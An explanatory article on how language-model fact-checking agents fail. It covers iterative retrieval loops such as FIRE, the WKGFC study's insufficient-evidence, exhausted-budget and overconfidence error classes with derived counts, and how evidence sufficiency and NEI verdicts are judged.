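# How fact-checking agents fail: insufficient evidence, exhausted retrieval budgets and overconfidence

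## How a fact-checking agent searches, stops and decides

A fact-checking agent is a language model that checks a claim by looking for evidence on its own. It writes a search query, reads the results, decides whether to search again, and eventually returns a verdict. Researchers have tried such agents on politicians' statements, health claims and text that other language models wrote.

You can't tell from a fact-checking agent's wrong verdict what caused the mistake. In *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of an agent they had built by whether it had too little evidence, had run out of permitted steps, or had answered from the first thing it found. Each of these failures happens at a particular point in the agent's process, so understanding them requires knowing how that process works.

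### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A claim is a statement that evidence could support or contradict, usually one sentence long. The evidence is text from Wikipedia, a stored archive of web pages or the live web, depending on which the system may search. The system compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict, which in most work is supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI). *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses NEI when the retrieved evidence is insufficient for any other verdict, and this does not imply that the claim is false. *OpenFC* has a separate verdict for cases where credible sources contradict each other and there is no sufficient basis for choosing between them. A system abstains when it answers NEI.

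The line between refuted and not enough info (NEI) can be hard to draw. *FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but annotators were meant to label the claim NEI because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not exclude a Canadian one. A system that answers "refuted", as many readers would, is marked wrong even though it found a relevant sentence and understood it. NEI in FEVER is also relative to Wikipedia, so the label covers claims that no amount of information there could settle, even if a newspaper archive could.

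Researchers measure these systems on benchmarks, which are collections of claims to which people have already attached labels. The system gives a verdict on each claim, and a script counts how often verdict and label agree. Many benchmarks also hold reference evidence, the passages that the annotators recorded as settling the claim. Gong and colleagues analysed failures on samples from five benchmarks:

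- FEVER contains 185,445 short claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, with the labels supported, refuted and NEI.
- HOVER, which Jiang, Bordia and colleagues presented in *HoVer* (2020), contains about 26,000 claims that each combine facts from two to four Wikipedia articles.
- LIAR-New, from *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* by Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), contains 1,957 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated between late September 2021 and November 2022, each with a note on whether it gives enough context to check.
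- AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, for which Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, gathered web evidence in the form of questions and answers.
- AggreFact-CNN, which Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) assembled in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, contains machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with human labels for whether each summary is consistent with its article.

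### Searching once, or searching again

The classic design has two stages, as Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* A retriever returns the *K* documents that best match the claim. A verifier then predicts a label from the claim and those documents. If the documents are about the wrong thing, the verifier cannot retrieve others.

This works well enough when the claim and evidence share vocabulary, but it breaks down when the system needs one fact before it can look up the next. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" as an example. Checking it takes three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The only content word that the passage about Alder shares with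 the claim is "France", so a search on the claim's wording may well miss it. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on HOVER with a simple word-matching retriever. Its top 100 documents included every article needed for 80% of the two-article claims, 39% of the three-article claims and 15% of the four-article claims.

A fact-checking agent in the full sense decides after each result whether to search again or give a verdict. It can also use what it has learned in later queries. If it searches for the founder of Acme and finds the name Mira, it can put that name into its next query. Some systems are only partly agents in this sense. FacTool and Factcheck-GPT have a language model write a batch of questions and search on all of them before it reads any results. SAFE, a system from 2024, writes its queries one at a time but always runs a preset number of searches before judging the claim.

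### The FIRE loop

*FIRE* (2024), by Xie, Xing and colleagues, introduced an early and influential agent of this kind, named for "Fact-checking with Iterative Retrieval and Verification". Usmanova and colleagues list FIRE among the systems that moved the field away from retrieving once and then verifying. Gong and colleagues, a group that includes two of FIRE's authors, compared their own agent with earlier systems and found FIRE the strongest of these overall.

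FIRE takes one short claim and labels it true or false. Its core is a single function, $f(c, E, k)$, implemented as a call to a language model with a fixed prompt.

Here $c$ is the claim, $E$ is the evidence collected so far, and $k$ is the model's knowledge from training. The function returns a final answer "if confident" and a search query otherwise.

On the first pass $E$ is empty, so the model relies only on its memory. If it is confident, it answers without searching. Otherwise it writes one Google query, which the prompt instructs it to aim at information that $E$ does not yet contain. The search tool returns short snippets rather than whole pages. FIRE joins them into a single string $e$ and adds it to the evidence, giving $E' = E \cup \{e\}$. It then repeats the same call with the larger set. FIRE never removes evidence, so a misleading snippet from the first search is still in the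 set at the fourth.

The retrieval budget is a limit $N$ on the number of searches, which keeps the agent from searching indefinitely on a difficult claim. Once the count reaches $N$, FIRE switches to a similar prompt, $f'(c, E, k)$, that no longer lets the model ask for a search. The model has to answer from what it has. This is a forced verdict, and FIRE's version is restrictive because its labels do not include NEI either. Suppose that $N$ is 2 and the claim is the one about Acme. The two searches find Mira and Alder and use up the budget, but the evidence does not include Alder's location. The sensible answer is NEI, but FIRE has to answer true or false.

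Xie and colleagues also let FIRE end the loop when consecutive queries or results are too similar, because models kept writing near-duplicate queries even under explicit instructions to look for something new. In their preferred setting, two in a row are enough. Claims for which the loop ends this way are hard to classify because the model's last output was a request for another search, as it is before a forced verdict, but the budget was not spent.

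FIRE's stopping rule, the condition that ends the search, amounts to the words "if confident". The prompt asks the model for an answer if the evidence permits a confident decision and for a query if it does not. FIRE computes no confidence score, so the model's choice between the two is the only sign of its confidence. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest a separate confidence estimate as future work.

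In a test on 559 claims from three datasets, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, searches cost $0.20 with FIRE and $2.93 with SAFE, at broadly similar accuracy. A search costs about a tenth of a cent, so FIRE ran roughly 200 searches. The model must therefore have judged well over half of the claims from memory alone. The risk of skipping those searches depends on how accurate its memory is.

### Other stopping rules

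Later systems mostly move the decision to stop out of that single call, or train a model to make it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes an agent that uses an outside scorer, either a small neural network or a separately prompted language model, to rate from 0 to 1 whether the evidence is sufficient. The agent stops when the score passes a threshold or it runs out of iterations. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed verifier produces a label after every retrieval, and a separate module compares the risk of stopping with the value of one more step. Wang and colleagues train one model to reason, search and stop, with a budget of 30 tool calls per claim.

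Gong and colleagues' agent begins with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. It can retrieve more of the graph, search the web, or give a verdict. If it runs out of steps and is still not confident, a special prompt makes it answer from the evidence it has.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which studies search agents that answer questions, uses $B$ for the budget of retrieval operations and $\tau(x)$ for the stopping time, the number of retrievals completed when the process ends on question $x$. When $\tau(x)$ is smaller than $B$, the budget did not end the search. When the two are equal, the agent may have run out of budget, or it may have found what it needed on the last permitted retrieval. To identify a forced verdict, we also need to know whether the agent would have kept searching.

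### Where a verdict can go wrong

A fact-checking agent can fail because the source it searches lacks the answer. Pavlíček and colleagues checked a sample of AVeriTeC claims against each claim's archived collection of web documents. The reference evidence cites web pages for 99 of these claims, and the archive contained every cited page for only 39 of them. An agent can't retrieve a missing page, although another page may contain the same fact. A source can also be wrong. In one of FIRE's failures, the retrieved text gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, but the correct figure was 427.

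When the source contains the answer, the agent still needs a query that finds it. Thorne and colleagues give the example claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". One sentence that refutes it calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't include the word "Hawaiian", so a query that uses only the claim's words may miss that sentence.

The agent then selects evidence from the search results. FIRE works from the snippets that the search engine supplies. The systems in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues pass at most eight passages to the judge, the component that reads the claim and evidence and returns the verdict. They reselect those passages whenever new results arrive, so an extra search can remove a passage that was needed for the verdict.

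An agent can stop searching too soon or too late. Stopping late wastes money, and *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* points out that further retrieval can also bring in noise or conflicting material.

An agent can also misread good evidence. FIRE's model judged one claim false because the claim named a "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" and the evidence mentioned only "Word-Cross Puzzle". Some apparent failures come from wrong benchmark labels. Xie and colleagues examined 135 of FIRE's failures by hand and attributed 11 to labels that were probably mistaken. For example, the benchmark labels as false the claim that choosing local, organic food in season can reduce emissions from transporting food over long distances.

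### Why accuracy does not locate the fault

End-to-end accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. It counts every wrong verdict the same, whether the cause was a missing page, a poorly worded query or a misread sentence.

Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that their system got wrong even though it found the right evidence and the judge interpreted it correctly. The claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge correctly concluded that the claim is refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation step then looked for a supporting passage, found none, and replaced the verdict with NEI. The claim scores zero for accuracy, just as it would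 if the search had found nothing.

A system can also reach the right verdict without the right evidence. The best baseline system in *FEVER* chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but the figure fell to 31.87% when Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for supported and refuted verdicts. For about 19% of claims, the system chose the right label without returning the annotated evidence. Some of those verdicts may have rested on good passages that the annotators missed, which Thorne and colleagues concede can happen, and the rest were right by luck. AVeriTeC's scoring likewise credits a verdict only when the system's evidence is close enough to the reference evidence.

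To locate a fault, a researcher needs the trajectory, the full record of an agent's searches, results, reasoning and verdict on one claim. By comparing it with the reference evidence, the researcher can check whether a query retrieved the needed passage, whether the passage reached the judge, and how the judge interpreted it. Even a complete trajectory doesn't contain the searches that the agent never ran, so researchers can still disagree about the fault. Suppose that FIRE answers "false" to the Acme claim after two searches. A third search would probably have placed Alder in France, so the budget was too small. A better second query might also have found a biography of Mira that named the country. And the model called the claim false when nothing in its evidence contradicted it. Which of these problems counts as the error depends on the rule that the researcher uses to classify errors.

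## The three error classes and how they were counted

Gong and colleagues classified errors by where their agent searched before it answered and whether it ran out of steps. Anyone who has the trajectories can apply such rules and get the same counts. But the names of the classes, such as "over-confidence", describe causes, which the agent's actions don't always reveal.

### How WKGFC gathers evidence

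The agent, WKGFC ("Web-enhanced Knowledge Graph Fact-Checking"), first searches Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so "Suva is the capital of Fiji" becomes (Fiji, capital, Suva). A program can follow links from one fact to another even when the later facts share no words with the claim, which makes a graph useful for checking claims that combine several facts.

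WKGFC matches each name in the claim to a Wikidata entry. It collects the relations that lead to and from those entries, has a language model rank them by relevance to the claim, and keeps the top four. It then does the same from the entries it has just reached, for up to four rounds. Building this initial graph can take 16 database queries before WKGFC makes its first decision, whereas FIRE makes its first decision from the model's memory alone.

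The model then chooses whether to expand the graph, search the web or answer, and it chooses again after each retrieval. For a web search, it writes a query for information the graph lacks. A language model filters the results for relevant passages, and WKGFC adds their content to the graph as new facts or as notes on existing entries. Because web pages can contain misinformation, Gong and colleagues designed the agent to search the web only when it finds the graph incomplete.

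WKGFC runs on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers can still use it. The proportions of the three error classes might differ for an agent built on a newer model.

Gong and colleagues tuned the prompt that tells GPT-4o how to choose its actions, without retraining the model. After each practice claim, the agent wrote a critique of its own run, which might attribute a wrong verdict to stopping too early or to mishandling a contradiction between the graph and the web. Gong and colleagues fed these critiques into a method that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced in *TextGrad* (2024). A language model uses the critiques to explain how the prompt should change, and a further call rewrites it. In one *TextGrad* example, a short prompt for a reasoning task gained instructions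 to list every item with its quantity and to double-check the total, and accuracy rose by 14 points.

The practice set for WKGFC had 150 claims from FEVER and HOVER that were not in the test data. Gong and colleagues used 100 of them to rewrite the prompt and 50 to choose the best version. Their scoring rewarded correct verdicts and sufficient evidence, and penalised unnecessary retrieval.

### Accuracy, and two tables that disagree

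For the tests, Gong and colleagues reduced every benchmark to two labels, supported and refuted. They removed claims that lacked verifiable evidence and counted partly correct or ambiguous ones as refuted. On AVeriTeC this left 465 claims, which matches the benchmark's 500-claim development set minus the 7% that Schlichtkrull and colleagues labelled as not having enough evidence. With only two labels, WKGFC, like FIRE, can't get credit for abstaining.

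The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on refuted claims. Only about 10% of the AggreFact-CNN summaries in the test are labeled refuted, so a system that always answered "supported" would be right about 90% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

WKGFC averaged 74.3% across seven benchmarks, against 68.9% for FIRE. On the five benchmarks in the error analysis, it scored 91.9% on FEVER, 81.3% on LIAR-New, 73.2% on AVeriTeC, 72.8% on HOVER and 58.4% on AggreFact-CNN. On AggreFact-CNN, WKGFC did not receive the summarized news articles and had to search for evidence itself.

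Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed. These are the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Version | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Graph and web, without the agent's choices | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Graph and agent, with tuned prompts | 76.5 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
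| Graph, web and agent, prompts not tuned | 89.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Full system | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Tuning the prompts added between 1.0 and 2.8 points. The web alone scored 7 to 10 points higher than the graph alone on all four benchmarks. On AVeriTeC, the web alone came within a point of the full system.

The last row should match the main results, but it does so only for FEVER and AVeriTeC. The score on HOVER is 69.8% here and 72.8% in the main table, and the score on LIAR-New is 70.8% here and 81.3% there. FIRE scored 72.8% on LIAR-New, so with the lower figure WKGFC would score below FIRE on that benchmark. With both lower figures, WKGFC's average lead over FIRE would shrink from 5.4 points to 3.5.

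### Three rules for sorting a wrong verdict

Gong and colleagues took the claims that WKGFC got wrong on five benchmarks and looked for three patterns in the trajectories:

- **Insufficient-evidence error** ("insufficient KG" in the paper, where KG means knowledge graph): the agent asked for a web search even after it had expanded the graph.
- **Exhausted-budget error** ("exceeding the maximum steps"): the agent took every retrieval step it was allowed, was still not confident, and gave a forced verdict.
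- **Overconfidence error** ("over-confidence"): the agent retrieved nothing beyond the initial graph and gave a wrong verdict from it.

To see how these rules work, take the invented claim "The Veldra Library is older than the Veldra Town Hall". The library opened in 1911 and the town hall in 1898, so the claim is false. The initial graph contains the library's opening year. For the town hall it contains only the year 1923, when builders renovated it. Suppose that the agent may take three more retrieval steps, never finds the year 1898, and always ends up treating 1923 as the year the town hall opened. It answers "supported" every time, but the class depends on the route it took:

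| Steps after the initial graph | How the run ends | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Expands the graph, then searches the web | The agent chooses to answer | Insufficient evidence |
| Expands the graph three times | The budget runs out | Exhausted budget |
| None | The agent chooses to answer | Overconfidence |
| Expands the graph, then searches the web twice | The budget runs out | Insufficient evidence and exhausted budget |
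| Expands the graph once | The agent chooses to answer | None |

The agent makes the same mistake about the same year in all five runs. The rules classify the runs by how the agent searched, not by what it misunderstood.

Gong and colleagues say their classes leave out runs like the one in the last row, where the agent asks for more of the graph but never for the web, and then answers before its steps run out. The classes also leave out execution errors, where the system itself malfunctions.

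### Most exhausted-budget errors are in two classes

Gong and colleagues report these shares of WKGFC's wrong verdicts, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Insufficient evidence | Exhausted budget | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 29.6 | 4.6 | 64.8 |
| HOVER | 74.6 | 74.1 | 19.8 |
| LIAR-New | 83.3 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| AVeriTeC | 75.0 | 72.5 | 15.0 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 98.3 | 98.0 | 1.3 |

On every benchmark except FEVER, the shares add up to well over 100%, so many errors must be in two classes at once. Gong and colleagues don't report how many, but their percentages set a minimum. The following calculation of that minimum is not in their paper.

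An overconfidence error can't be in either of the other classes, because the agent retrieved nothing after the initial graph. On HOVER, 19.8% of errors are overconfidence errors, which leaves 80.2% for the other two classes. Those classes contain 74.6% and 74.1% of all errors, or 148.7% together. At least 68.5% of errors (148.7 minus 80.2) must therefore be in both. If $I$, $B$ and $O$ are the percentages for insufficient evidence, exhausted budget and overconfidence, the rule is

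$$\text{share in both} \ge I + B - (100 - O).$$

The 68.5 points make up 92% of HOVER's exhausted-budget errors. The same reasoning limits how many errors can be outside all three classes. The results for all five benchmarks, again derived from the published percentages, are:

| Benchmark | Errors in both classes, at least | Part of the exhausted-budget errors this makes up | Errors in no class |
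|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0% | No overlap implied | 1.0% to 5.6% |
| HOVER | 68.5% | 92% | 0% to 5.6% |
| LIAR-New | 60.0% | 100% | 0% |
| AVeriTeC | 62.5% | 86% | 0% to 10.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 97.6% | Over 99% | 0% to 0.4% |

So on four of the five benchmarks, nearly every failed run that used up its budget had also requested web search after expanding the graph. Most failed runs that made this request also ran out of steps, including at least 92% of them on HOVER and 72% on LIAR-New. Outside FEVER, the table of shares therefore mostly separates runs that answered immediately from runs that kept searching, usually to the limit, rather than separating three distinct problems.

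Overlap of this kind is acceptable if readers know its size. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching and then reading passages. They distinguished wrong answers given without adequate reading from those given after the agent had read at least one passage of the reference evidence. A wrong answer can fit both descriptions if the agent read one relevant passage and skipped another. Roh and Han checked the classes in a fixed order and put each wrong answer in the first one it fit, so that the classes add up to 100%. They then recounted, allowing both labels. Of 3,807 wrong answers, between 11.2% and 13.1% fit both, depending on the software used to match names in the text. The minimum overlap for WKGFC on HOVER is more than five times as large.

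### How many claims the percentages stand for

Gong and colleagues report what percentage of errors fell into each class but not the total number of errors. For FEVER, the total can be calculated from their other figures. They tested 1,332 FEVER claims, half supported and half refuted, so balanced accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. WKGFC's balanced accuracy was 91.9%, so it got 8.1% of the claims wrong, or about 108. The three percentages correspond to 32 insufficient-evidence errors, 5 exhausted-budget errors and 70 overconfidence errors. Dividing these counts by 108 gives the reported 29.6%, 4.6% and 64.8%, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right. The counts add up to 107, so at least one error is in no class.

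HOVER also has 1,332 claims in equal halves, but the disagreement between the two accuracy tables leaves two possible totals. WKGFC made about 362 errors if its accuracy was 72.8%, and about 402 if it was 69.8%. Neither total reproduces all three HOVER shares to the decimal, so the counts that follow are approximate:

| Class | FEVER errors | HOVER errors |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 32 | 270 to 300 |
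| Exhausted budget | 5 | 268 to 298 |
| Overconfidence | 70 | 72 to 80 |

WKGFC made about as many overconfidence errors on HOVER as on FEVER, from the same number of claims. These made up 64.8% of its errors on FEVER and 19.8% on HOVER, because it made few other errors on FEVER. Gong and colleagues describe overconfidence errors as more pronounced on benchmarks like FEVER, where one fact is usually enough to settle a claim, but this is true only of their share of errors.

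The shares for the smaller benchmarks may be based on very few claims. The LIAR-New shares are consistent with 30 errors, split into classes of 25, 18 and 5. These add up to 48 because the 18 exhausted-budget errors are counted twice. A multiple of 30 would also fit, but if the total is 30, reclassifying one claim would change a share by more than three points. The AggreFact-CNN shares are consistent with about 300 errors. If those are all the errors WKGFC made on that benchmark, it got more than half of the 558 summaries wrong.

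### Does a web search mean that evidence was missing?

Gong and colleagues conclude that gaps in the knowledge graph are the main source of errors on complex benchmarks and on those further removed from Wikipedia. Their other experiments give this some support. Searching only the web beat searching only the graph on every benchmark. When they varied how far the graph search extended, the agent needed at least four rounds for good results on HOVER, while its results on FEVER levelled off quickly.

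The rule doesn't test for this, however. It records only that the agent requested a web search, which the agent does when it judges the graph to be incomplete, and that judgment can be mistaken. The rule also doesn't check what happened after the request, so if the search had found the town hall's opening year and the agent had misread it, the run would still count as an insufficient-evidence error. Overconfidence errors can involve just as little evidence. In the Veldra example, the agent that answered immediately had less information than any of the others.

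Someone has to read the evidence to judge whether it is sufficient to settle the claim, even when the system has found the right documents. On AVeriTeC, Pavlíček and colleagues could tell when their system had found every page cited in the reference evidence, but they did not treat this as proof that the retrieved text was sufficient.

An agent's decision to keep searching can also be a poor guide to whether it has enough evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely act on their own judgements of search results, and keep querying a source after rating its results useless. Telling them that they could answer without evidence did not fix this. Qwen3-8B then stopped earlier, but did so whether or not evidence had arrived. In a test where the source failed three times and then recovered, the model answered 55% of the questions before it had received a real result.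 Qwen3-8B is a small model and GPT-4o may do better, but a request for another search is still weak evidence that something was missing.

### Does an early answer mean that the agent was too confident?

No rule measures confidence either. As with FIRE, the only sign of confidence is the agent's choice of action. An agent that answers from the initial graph therefore counts as confident even if it was guessing, while one that searches twice and then states a false verdict with complete certainty does not count as overconfident. Roh and Han classify trajectories similarly, but they say their labels are "not claims about latent model cognition". The same caution applies to the "over-confidence" label in WKGFC.

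Calling the early answers overconfident also requires knowing how often they were right. If WKGFC answered 1,000 FEVER claims from the initial graph and got 70 wrong, it was right 93% of the time, so stopping early was reasonable. If it answered only 140 that way and got the same 70 wrong, it was wrong half the time. The error table covers only wrong verdicts, so it is consistent with both cases and doesn't show which error class would be worth fixing first.

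### Are exhausted budgets a problem of multi-hop claims?

Gong and colleagues found that exhausted-budget errors were more frequent on multi-hop tasks, where claims require several connected facts, and gave HOVER's 74.1% as the example. The comparison with FEVER supports this finding. Both benchmarks draw on Wikipedia and contributed the same number of claims, but the reconstructed counts are 5 errors on FEVER and more than 250 on HOVER.

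The other benchmarks fit less well. The share on AVeriTeC is 72.5%, almost the same as on HOVER, although AVeriTeC consists of real claims that weren't written to require several hops. Some of them still do, since Schlichtkrull and colleagues broke each claim down into 2.6 questions on average and let later questions build on earlier ones. That doesn't explain AggreFact-CNN, which has the highest share at 98.0%. There the agent lacked the article that the labels depend on, and more steps would help only if it happened to find that article. An agent can use up its budget because the claim takes many steps to check or because it can't get the evidence, and the rule counts both as the same error.

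## Insufficient evidence

Evidence is sufficient for a claim if a competent reader could use it to decide whether the claim is true. Reading the evidence shows whether it is sufficient, but to know what to fix, we also have to find out why any evidence is missing.

### Sufficiency, relevance and the NEI label

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for systems that answer questions from retrieved text. A question $Q$ with a context $C$ has sufficient context if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. For a fact-checking agent, the question is whether the claim is true, and the context is the evidence.

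Evidence can be sufficient and still support a wrong answer, as FIRE's evidence on the Amazon's mammal species did. The reader may combine facts from the text but may not supply links that it lacks. In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The country would be clear if the text added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

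Relevance is a weaker property than sufficiency, because a passage can be on the right subject without settling the claim. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between fact-checking systems. Human evaluators rated 79% of the systems' evidence as mostly or very relevant, but found that 41% of the evidence covered little or none of the reference evidence. Some of that 41% may still have been sufficient, because different evidence can be used to check the same claim. For example, one could compare drinking in South Africa with drinking elsewhere on the continent using the country's rank among African countries or its alcohol consumption in litres per person.

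Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, stress that insufficiency depends on both the claim and the set of evidence being considered. But a benchmark's "not enough information" (NEI) label is based on the benchmark's own source, such as Wikipedia for FEVER. If an agent doesn't find enough evidence for a claim labelled "supported", NEI is the right verdict on the evidence it has, but the benchmark marks that verdict wrong.

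### Seven reasons why evidence falls short

Take again the invented claim that the Veldra Library, which opened in 1911, is older than the Veldra Town Hall, which opened in 1898. An agent could fail to settle it for any of these reasons:

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence exists | Nobody recorded when the town hall opened | Answer NEI |
| The evidence is outside the source | Only a local newspaper has the date, and the agent searches Wikipedia | Add a source |
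| The search missed it | The date is in an article about the architect, whom no query names | Write better queries |
| The system dropped it | The search returned the article, but the judge never received the passage | Select better, or pass on more text |
| It covers part of the claim | The evidence has the library's date only | Check each part and search for the rest |
| It concerns the wrong entity | The date belongs to a town hall in another Veldra | Confirm the entity before using the passage |
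| Sources conflict | One page has 1898 and another has 1923 | Compare the sources, or report the conflict |

A judge that reads only the final passages can't distinguish many of these cases, because the same information is missing whether nobody recorded the date, the agent searched the wrong source, or the system dropped the passage. People also find it hard to classify gaps from the text alone. Qiu and colleagues had two annotators check passages that were close to a claim's subject but supposedly insufficient. The annotators agreed well on whether the passages were insufficient, with a kappa of 0.743, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When they named the kind of insufficiency, such as partial or near-miss evidence, kappa fell to 0.363.

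### Tracing where the evidence was lost

The reference evidence makes some of these cases easier to separate. FEVER's annotators often recorded several alternative sets of sentences for a claim, each of them enough to settle it. Pavlíček and colleagues count the evidence for claim $i$ as complete if the retrieved sentences $P_i$ include at least one whole set $A$ from the recorded alternatives $\mathcal{A}_i$:

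$$C_i = \mathbf{1}(\exists A \in \mathcal{A}_i : A \subseteq P_i).$$

They applied this test to the source, to the search results and to the passages that reached the judge. For AVeriTeC they counted whether every web page that the reference evidence cites was present. FEVER 2.0 is a set of claims that people wrote to be difficult for fact-checking systems. With a single search per claim, the counts were:

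| Claims with complete reference evidence | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assessed | 66 | 62 | 99 |
| In the source | 66 | 62 | 39 |
| In the search results | 54 | 57 | 9 |
| In the passages for the judge | 54 | 55 | 6 |

On Wikipedia, most of the missing evidence was missing because the search failed to retrieve it. On AVeriTeC, the source was incomplete for 60 claims, and the search missed pages for another 30. These numbers overstate how often evidence was insufficient, because other pages may contain the same facts.

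An agent that chose its own searches lost more evidence at the last step. It found complete evidence for 48 FEVER claims and 50 FEVER 2.0 claims, but passed complete evidence to the judge for only 43 and 42 of them. A larger retrieval budget wouldn't have helped with the other 5 and 8 claims, since the agent had already found what it needed.

Better queries can find much of the evidence that a search misses. Akhtar and colleagues found that searching the web for the claim's own wording produced complete evidence for 6 of 20 AVeriTeC claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had earlier found complete evidence for 9 with model-written questions and 16 with annotator-written ones. The full set of queries behind the shared task's archive produced it for 19. Some of those queries drew on the annotators' answers, which an agent wouldn't have, so the 19 reflects how much evidence was on the web rather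 than how much an agent could expect to find.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) address evidence that covers only part of a claim. Their method splits the claim into minimal conditions and checks each one against the evidence before deciding whether to support the claim, refute it or abstain. The Veldra claim depends on two dates, so a missing date would show up as an unconfirmed condition. They tested six models on two scientific benchmarks and found that accuracy differed only modestly between models, while abstention did much to control errors.

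Splitting the claim helps less when the evidence is about the wrong entity, because such evidence looks complete. If the town hall in the other Veldra opened in 1935, a passage about it would seem to prove the claim. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) examined 250 errors by hand and found that retrieval failures were the main bottleneck, especially passages about the wrong entity. Their system abstains when its confidence is low, but they warn that such passages can produce confident errors.

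### Removing evidence on purpose

Researchers can also create insufficient evidence to test whether a model notices. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) started with claims that three models had labelled correctly using the full reference evidence. They deleted a sentence or a grammatically optional phrase, such as a date or an adverb, from the evidence. Annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. One claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows that he revised it but not by how much.

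Atanasova and colleagues collected 1,000 cases in which all three models classified the shortened evidence as sufficient. Annotators disagreed with the models in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three models classified the evidence as insufficient, and annotators agreed in 972. The models were therefore much less reliable when they classified evidence as sufficient, but the 43% disagreement rate doesn't apply to deletions in general because the cases were selected by the models' answers. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by missing dates and 21% of those left by missing adverbs.

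These were BERT-type models, far weaker than current ones. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues ran a related test in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They removed all the reference evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims and left only passages that annotators had written for other claims on similar topics. Single judges and systems with several roles still reached a verdict other than NEI on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can learn the answer in training.

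The model abstained on about nine claims in ten when the passages had been written for other claims, but such passages are fairly easy to reject. In their work on tracing evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues tested the same 9-billion-parameter model on 65 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI. It labelled 49 correctly when it could search only a small store, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it labelled only 14 correctly, and 48 of its 51 errors were verdicts of supported or refuted. Wikipedia didn't settle these claims, at least according to the annotators, but it had pages on their subjects, and the model treated those pages as enough evidence.

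Training can produce the same weakness. Qiu and colleagues trained a small model on "not enough information" (NEI) examples whose only evidence was a placeholder for "no evidence". It recognised every placeholder in the test but none of the 54 cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. In most of its errors, it called the claim supported. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from 2024, recognised 96% of these cases without special training, partly because it answered NEI too often. After training on placeholders alone, it recognised 1%. Training on a mixture of easy and hard examples instead brought this to 86% and also made the model better at recognising refuted claims. A high score on NEI claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what evidence came with them.

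### Asking a model whether the evidence is sufficient

Reading every trajectory by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues tested whether a model could judge if a context was sufficient to answer a question. People labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Many of the contexts had text that was close to the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the context contained the correct answer gave 81% agreement, and this check requires knowing the answer in advance.

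Joren and colleagues used a rater to divide questions from three datasets by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. In one dataset, whose questions require combining several facts, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of questions. Models from 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when their context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training, but they also list cases where a guess is likely to succeed. A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and so does a guess on a claim with two possible verdicts.

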